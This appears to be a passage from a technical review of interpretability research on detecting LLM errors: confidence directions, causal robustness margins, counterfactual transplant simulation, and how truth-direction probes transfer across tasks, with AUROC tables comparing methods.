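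*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes two directions in the activations of Gemma 4, one for stated confidence and one for confidence from log-probabilities. Subtracting from each direction the part that points along the other separates them. Steering with what remained of either direction still changed how often the model abstained, so each kind of confidence has some influence that doesn't run along the other's direction.

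The two directions were much closer in Gemma 3, with a cosine of about 0.80 at layer 32. Removing one direction's component along the other therefore leaves a vector about 0.6 times as long as the original. Later layers can combine even perpendicular directions into one quantity, so separate directions at one layer may still feed into, or come from, a single calculation.

### Accuracy and uncertainty in the same layers

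Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the parts of a model that produce its answers are largely the same as those that produce its uncertainty. Their experiments covered eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of questions, mostly about facts.

A probe estimated uncertainty from the final layer at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. It was trained to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that would be right. The experiment then compared how the same changes to the model affected the probe's estimate and the model's accuracy.

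The first test erased the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and then restored the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring one place recovered half of the right answer's lost probability, it should also have recovered half of the probe's lost confidence. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases and did better than chance ($p < 0.05$) in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

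They also removed one attention or MLP layer at a time. The layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median $R^2$ was only 0.33. In a third test, they removed random sets of layers and estimated how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's estimate. Across 32 combinations, one set of contributions explained between 6% and 53% of the variance in the other, with a median of about 20%.

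Some overlap was inevitable because the probe reads the same final vector that the model turns into the first token of its answer. Any change that ruins this vector harms both the answer and the probe's estimate. Removing a whole layer can also make a model incoherent, as Teplica and colleagues point out, and accuracy and the probe's estimate then change together for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

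Retrieving an answer and assessing it could be separate processes even if both depend on the same layer, because a layer contains many neurons. Suppose some neurons in a layer retrieve the capital of France and others register how familiar the question is. Removing the layer disables both functions, even if neither group of neurons depends on the other. Testing whether they are separate would require disabling each group on its own. Teplica and colleagues also found that, for a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also Google, but raised the probe's confidence.

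Kumaran and colleagues found an assessment at a different token from the one that produces the answer, but this doesn't show that a separate process makes the assessment either. A transformer applies the same layers at every token, so the model may use the same stored facts to produce the answer and later to judge it. The two studies are also compatible because the probe in *SCIURus* estimates whether the model will know the answer, while the activations at the line break reflect a particular answer.

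Interventions on smaller parts of a model give clearer evidence of a checking mechanism. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its solutions. In CountDown, the model can check its result against the target in the prompt. A trivia question includes no such target, so the three heads may reveal little about how a model judges a remembered fact.

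### How large a push changes the answer

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) uses an intervention to detect wrong answers. Its causal robustness margin is the smallest perturbation of the activations that changes the meaning of the answer. A small margin should indicate a fragile answer that is more likely to be wrong.

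The push needs a direction. For this they use the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. It gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They read off the leading word at each of the last ten layers, just before the answer begins, and choose the one that appears most often. They then push all ten layers along that word's direction:

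$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at a layer and $v$ is the word's direction there. They try $\alpha$ = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.50, both towards the word and away from it. The margin is the first size that changes the answer. A very stable answer can take 100 extra runs.

The margin uses no marked answers. On its own it had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 over three models and five datasets. It did worse than maximum token probability (averaged over the tokens of the answer) in 11 of the 15 combinations. Komanduri and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the token probability with and without the margin. These are the AUROCs before and after adding it:

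| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.505 → 0.564 | 0.501 → 0.574 | 0.512 → 0.566 |
| TriviaQA | 0.828 → 0.840 | 0.810 → 0.822 | 0.761 → 0.793 |
| SciQ | 0.673 → 0.722 | 0.671 → 0.696 | 0.723 → 0.733 |
| PopQA (lesser-known entities) | 0.809 → 0.808 | 0.806 → 0.821 | 0.807 → 0.830 |
| MedQA | 0.755 → 0.730 | 0.656 → 0.653 | 0.617 → 0.589 |

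The margin added nothing to token probability on the medical questions or for Llama on PopQA. Adding the margin can lower the AUROC because logistic regression fits probabilities rather than rankings and can only add the two scores with fixed weights. A more flexible predictor might have avoided the drop.

The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, where token probability did no better than chance. But the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.573 to 0.579 on that dataset, which matched or beat the combination in every case. An AUROC below 0.6 also leaves most confident misconceptions undetected.

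The margin may partly be another measure of output confidence. Suppose the answer is a single token whose logit leads its closest rival's by 2, and each increase of 0.01 in the push reduces the lead by 0.5. The margin is then 0.04, and with a lead of 6 it would be 0.12. If the push is equally effective on every question, the margin ranks answers exactly as the gap between the top two logits does. In a real model the effect of the push varies, so the two rankings can differ. Komanduri and colleagues report that the margin correlates with token probability, entropy and agreement between samples, but they don't compare it with that gap.

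They also tested whether learning a fact increases the margin. After they trained Llama on Wikipedia facts about certain people and things, its accuracy on questions about those subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%. On the questions it newly got right, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. For Qwen, the margin also rose from 0.030 to 0.046 on questions about subjects left out of the training, while accuracy hardly changed. Training on a fact normally raises the probability of the right answer too, so we would expect a larger margin after training even if the margin only tracked output confidence.

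## Changed conditions: which signals still predict errors?

In most of the comparisons so far, a detector's training and test questions came from the same source. In use, a system also receives questions with new subjects, wordings and formats. These changes may alter how the model itself works, which can affect any score, including max-softmax confidence. Even if the model works as before, the new questions may not resemble the detector's training set, which affects only detectors that need training. Under such changes, ordinary probes often no longer outperform the baseline. In one study, the performance of signals tied to a known step of the computation fell much less.

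### Two ways to use a known step

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whether an item's price lies between two bounds, for example whether $8.50 is between $5 and $10. Earlier research had found that language models solve this task by separately checking whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answering yes if both hold.

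To find where the model stores the result of a check, Huang and colleagues looked for a direction $q$ (of length 1) in the residual stream. They took pairs of questions that the model answers correctly, called a base and a source, and replaced the base run's component along $q$ with the source run's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (q \cdot h_{\text{source}} - q \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,q$$

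If the component along $q$ is −2 in the base run and 3 in the source run, the edit adds $5q$ and leaves everything at right angles to $q$ unchanged. Training adjusts $q$ until the edited runs give the answers that the two-check account predicts. For the price task, one direction per check was enough, in layers 8 to 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

**Counterfactual simulation** uses these transplants to score a new answer. If the model answers yes to the $8.50 question using its usual method, both checks came out true. Transplanting the upper check from this run into an old run that failed only that check, such as one asking whether $9 is between $2 and $6, should then change the old answer from no to yes. The same should happen with the lower check and an old question that fails only that one. If the model answers no to the new question, the test uses old questions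 whose answer is yes, and at least one of the two transplants should change that answer to no. The score is the share of old questions whose answers change as expected.

**Value probing** takes less compute because it needs no transplants. A linear classifier learns to predict a check's value from its direction, and the score is the probability of the more likely value. If the classifier's logit for "true" is 3, the score is 0.95, and if it is 0.1, the score is 0.52. This is max-softmax confidence applied to an intermediate step instead of the answer. For prices, a score near 0.5 may simply mean that the price is close to a bound, which is clear from the question itself.

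### Results on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues used four more tasks, in which the model had to name the one person in a sentence whose name appears only once, give the country of a city, answer MMLU questions, and obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs on familiar prompts. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the first tokens of the reply, and the ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt.

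| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Unrepeated name | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Country of a city | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.773 | 0.904 |

They then changed the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but left the right method the same, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign:

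| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Price range, typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Unrepeated name, reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Country, prompt in Japanese | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
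| Country, other examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, other option labels | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

The ordinary probe fell by 0.17 on average, twice as much as confidence, and ended slightly below confidence even though it was trained on marked answers. Simulation fell by only 0.04. Huang and colleagues report that simulation improves on prior baselines by 13.84% on average. This matches the difference between 0.862 and 0.723, so it is a gain of about 0.14 in AUROC, not a 13.84% increase over the baseline's score.

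The paper describes causal features as comparable to confidence or slightly better on familiar prompts. That is a fair summary of the two methods together, since value probing was a little worse than confidence. But simulation already led confidence by 0.10 on those prompts, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on changed conditions.

How well confidence predicts errors also depends on how it is computed. On the price task, the probability of the word "yes" or "no" alone had an AUROC of 0.498 on familiar prompts, compared with 0.793 for the average over the first tokens. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the probability of the answer tokens reached 0.931 and beat simulation, but it scored 0.491 on the reworded prompts. A temperature of 2 slightly raised the AUROC of confidence on familiar price questions, to 0.804, but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.498 with the other currency.

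The clearest evidence that the known step matters is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who trained one correctness probe at the last token of the prompt and another of the same kind at the location of the causal variable. The two probes scored the same on familiar price and country questions. On all six changed versions of the price, name and country tasks, the probe at the causal variable did better, averaging 0.81 against 0.70. Both probes had the same kind of training labels, so the labels can't explain this gap.

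### What simulation can catch

Another test on the country task varied the size of the change. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and AUROC was 0.903 for confidence and 0.932 for simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.693, while the AUROC for simulation was nearly unchanged at 0.931.

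A likely reason is that the model sometimes just copied "Suriname" from the prompt, which can give the answer a very high probability. But if the activations at the city's name still represent France, transplanting them into another run produces "France" rather than "Suriname", and the mismatch reveals the error. Simulation is therefore well suited to answers the model didn't reach by its usual route.

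It is less suited to detecting errors on that route. Suppose the model wrongly represents $8.50 as below an upper bound of $8 and answers yes. If that representation is strong, transplanting it will turn other answers into yes, and the wrong answer will get a high score. The same applies when the model strongly represents something false about a city. It may still detect some of these errors because the model represents the false value weakly.

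For the name task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value of the variable to come from either the model's answer or the input. If it comes from the input, the detector is in effect given the right answer, which would make the AUROC of 0.999 less impressive. More generally, anyone who knows the full method for a task can write a program that solves it, and a few lines of code would check every price answer perfectly.

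The mechanism is fully known only for the price and name tasks, and partly known for the other three, where a detector would be more useful. For MMLU, the only known variable is the position of the option the model has picked, in every subject, and the transplant takes place at the last token of the prompt. This is close to reading the output, and simulation does about as well as confidence there.

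### The cost of a known step

Someone first has to work out how the model solves the task. For most tasks, finding the directions then took 10,000 pairs made from about 1,000 correctly answered questions. Huang and colleagues list simulation as needing no wrong answers, but they picked the best layer by its AUROC on validation data, which must include some wrong answers. Each new answer also requires one extra run for every old question to transplant into. They didn't run simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the method to a model's verdicts on computer programs, with 16 extra runs per program.

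### A direction that transfers between factual questions

Ordinary probes don't always fail on new data. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and scored new questions by their position along the resulting direction. They found the direction on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. These are the ranges of AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

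| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The classifier in the last column had no access to the model. It learned from text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a question. On familiar questions from TriviaQA, it beat the internal direction for five of the six models. On new factual questions, the internal direction usually did much better, which suggests that it depends less on the topics in its training set.

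The signal may still reflect something simple, such as how well known a person or place is. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Fame helps predict whether a model can recall a fact but not whether it can solve a word problem, which would explain why the signal fails on GSM8K. It works on simple sums, so it doesn't fail on all numerical questions.

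A direction found on TriviaQA classified GSM8K questions with an accuracy of 0.50. Refitting it on GSM8K helped only a little, raising the accuracy to about 0.66. The model may make many of its mistakes after it starts calculating, too late for a probe on the question to detect them.

A threshold may fail to transfer even when the ranking does. For Ministral 8B, the direction from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities, but its accuracy was 0.50 with a threshold also chosen on TriviaQA. The study doesn't include max-softmax confidence, so it can't show whether the transferred direction beats it. Max-softmax confidence has a similar problem with thresholds, as the food photographs in low light showed.

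### Are truth directions orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on the final hidden states of answers to seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions but generally not between kinds of task. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity between their weight vectors was below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and another set of general questions, with a similarity above 0.7.

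"Orthogonal" overstates how far apart the directions are. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much a probe's AUROC fell on another task.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a better measure for probes that separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies. They weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

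$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, two probes might have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) on data with a variance of 100 along the first dimension, 0.01 along the second, and no correlation between the two. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their weighted cosine is 0.998, because the dimension on which they disagree hardly varies. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because probes trained on the target data were nearly perfect, so any probe that gives similar scores must do well too. The weighted cosine also can't predict transfer in advance, because computing it requires a probe already fitted to the new task.

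In both studies, poor transfer between tasks did not rule out a shared direction. When Azizian and colleagues trained one linear probe on all seven datasets together, it performed only slightly worse than probes trained on each dataset separately. Ying and colleagues likewise found a single probe that worked on every kind of truth and lying they tested, although probes trained on plain statements scored close to chance on lies told to please the user. Such a direction is hard to find without labels from the new task. Training on six of the seven datasets and testing on the remaining one still gave substantially worse results, and a more complex network with 16 small expert probes didn't help.

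A near-perfect score on familiar data can also come from a superficial feature. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

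### When refitting pays

The baseline can rank a new set of questions without any marked answers, so a trained detector has to outperform it by enough to justify collecting labels. The detector may need relatively few labels. In *No Answer Needed*, 160 marked answers gave a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of nearly 50,000. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of trained probe and found that the best ones improved only modestly with more than 128 to 256 labels. But someone has to notice when the kind of task changes and collect new labels each time.

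Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured what happens without refitting. They kept the test questions fixed and moved the training data further away, over more than 2,000 probes. Their baseline was the probability of the whole answer, which is an output-side signal but not max-softmax confidence. Their measure is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, with a small neural network on the middle layer as the probe:

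| Probe's training data | Probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The baseline stays at 0.57 because only the probe's training data changed. The probe beats it by 0.06 when its training data match the questions and trails it by 0.25 in the last row. If the scores are averaged, which is only a rough approximation, the probe does worse than the baseline overall once about a fifth of the questions come from a different task. On Gemma 2 9B, the same probe trailed the baseline even with matching training data, scoring 0.58 against 0.64. Only one of the probes and hybrids in the main comparison beat the baseline on short answers after a change of training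 data, by 0.02. The drop in performance was smaller when a language model marked the answers instead of an automatic text-matching score.

For long answers such as summaries, the baseline did no better than chance, scoring −0.01 for Llama. The probe reached 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 on other data. Refitting the probe is more useful here, because no good alternative works without fitting.

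A compromise is to rely on the probe mainly where it is likely to work. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each input lay from the training data and gave the answer probability more weight as that distance grew. For Llama's short answers, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data and between 0.57 and 0.61 on changed data. For long answers, it did worse than the probe alone on familiar data because it gave some weight to the answer probability, which carried no information for those answers.

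Simply accepting fewer answers means rejecting many right ones. Azizian and colleagues set thresholds for transferred probes, aiming to let at most 30% of wrong answers pass as right. Without adjustment, 34% passed and the probes accepted 52% of the right answers. The most cautious method let 9% pass, but it accepted only a quarter of the right answers.

### What transfer says about mechanism

A signal that measures a step the model uses to answer should keep working as long as the model uses that step. Huang and colleagues' changed prompts fit this prediction closely, partly because they defined a change as one that leaves the correct method the same. A question with three price bounds would need a different method, and nothing suggests their detector would work on it.

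Failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism than it may seem. Recalling a city's country and solving a word problem probably involve different steps, so a signal tied to one could fail on the other and still be mechanistic. Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier, which didn't carry over from word problems to formal expressions, could be an example.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that a signal helps produce the answer. A direction that tracks fame, for example, could predict errors on many factual datasets without affecting the answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their most general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. The direction that transfers best may therefore have no useful causal role. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*,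 Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a small model that classified strings of brackets, and could predict its behaviour on new inputs from attention patterns alone, without interventions.

Huang and colleagues also found that a causal role isn't enough for good error detection. Some representations in earlier layers strongly controlled the answer but predicted errors poorly on changed prompts, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. To call a detector mechanistic, researchers need interventions that tie it to a step in the model's computation, and a separate test that the state of this step predicts errors.

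Simulation passes both tests on the price task, but it doesn't reveal a separate process that assesses the answer. The two price checks produce the answer, so they also help determine its output probability. The transplants test how well those checks worked, and the probability of the final words may no longer reflect that.
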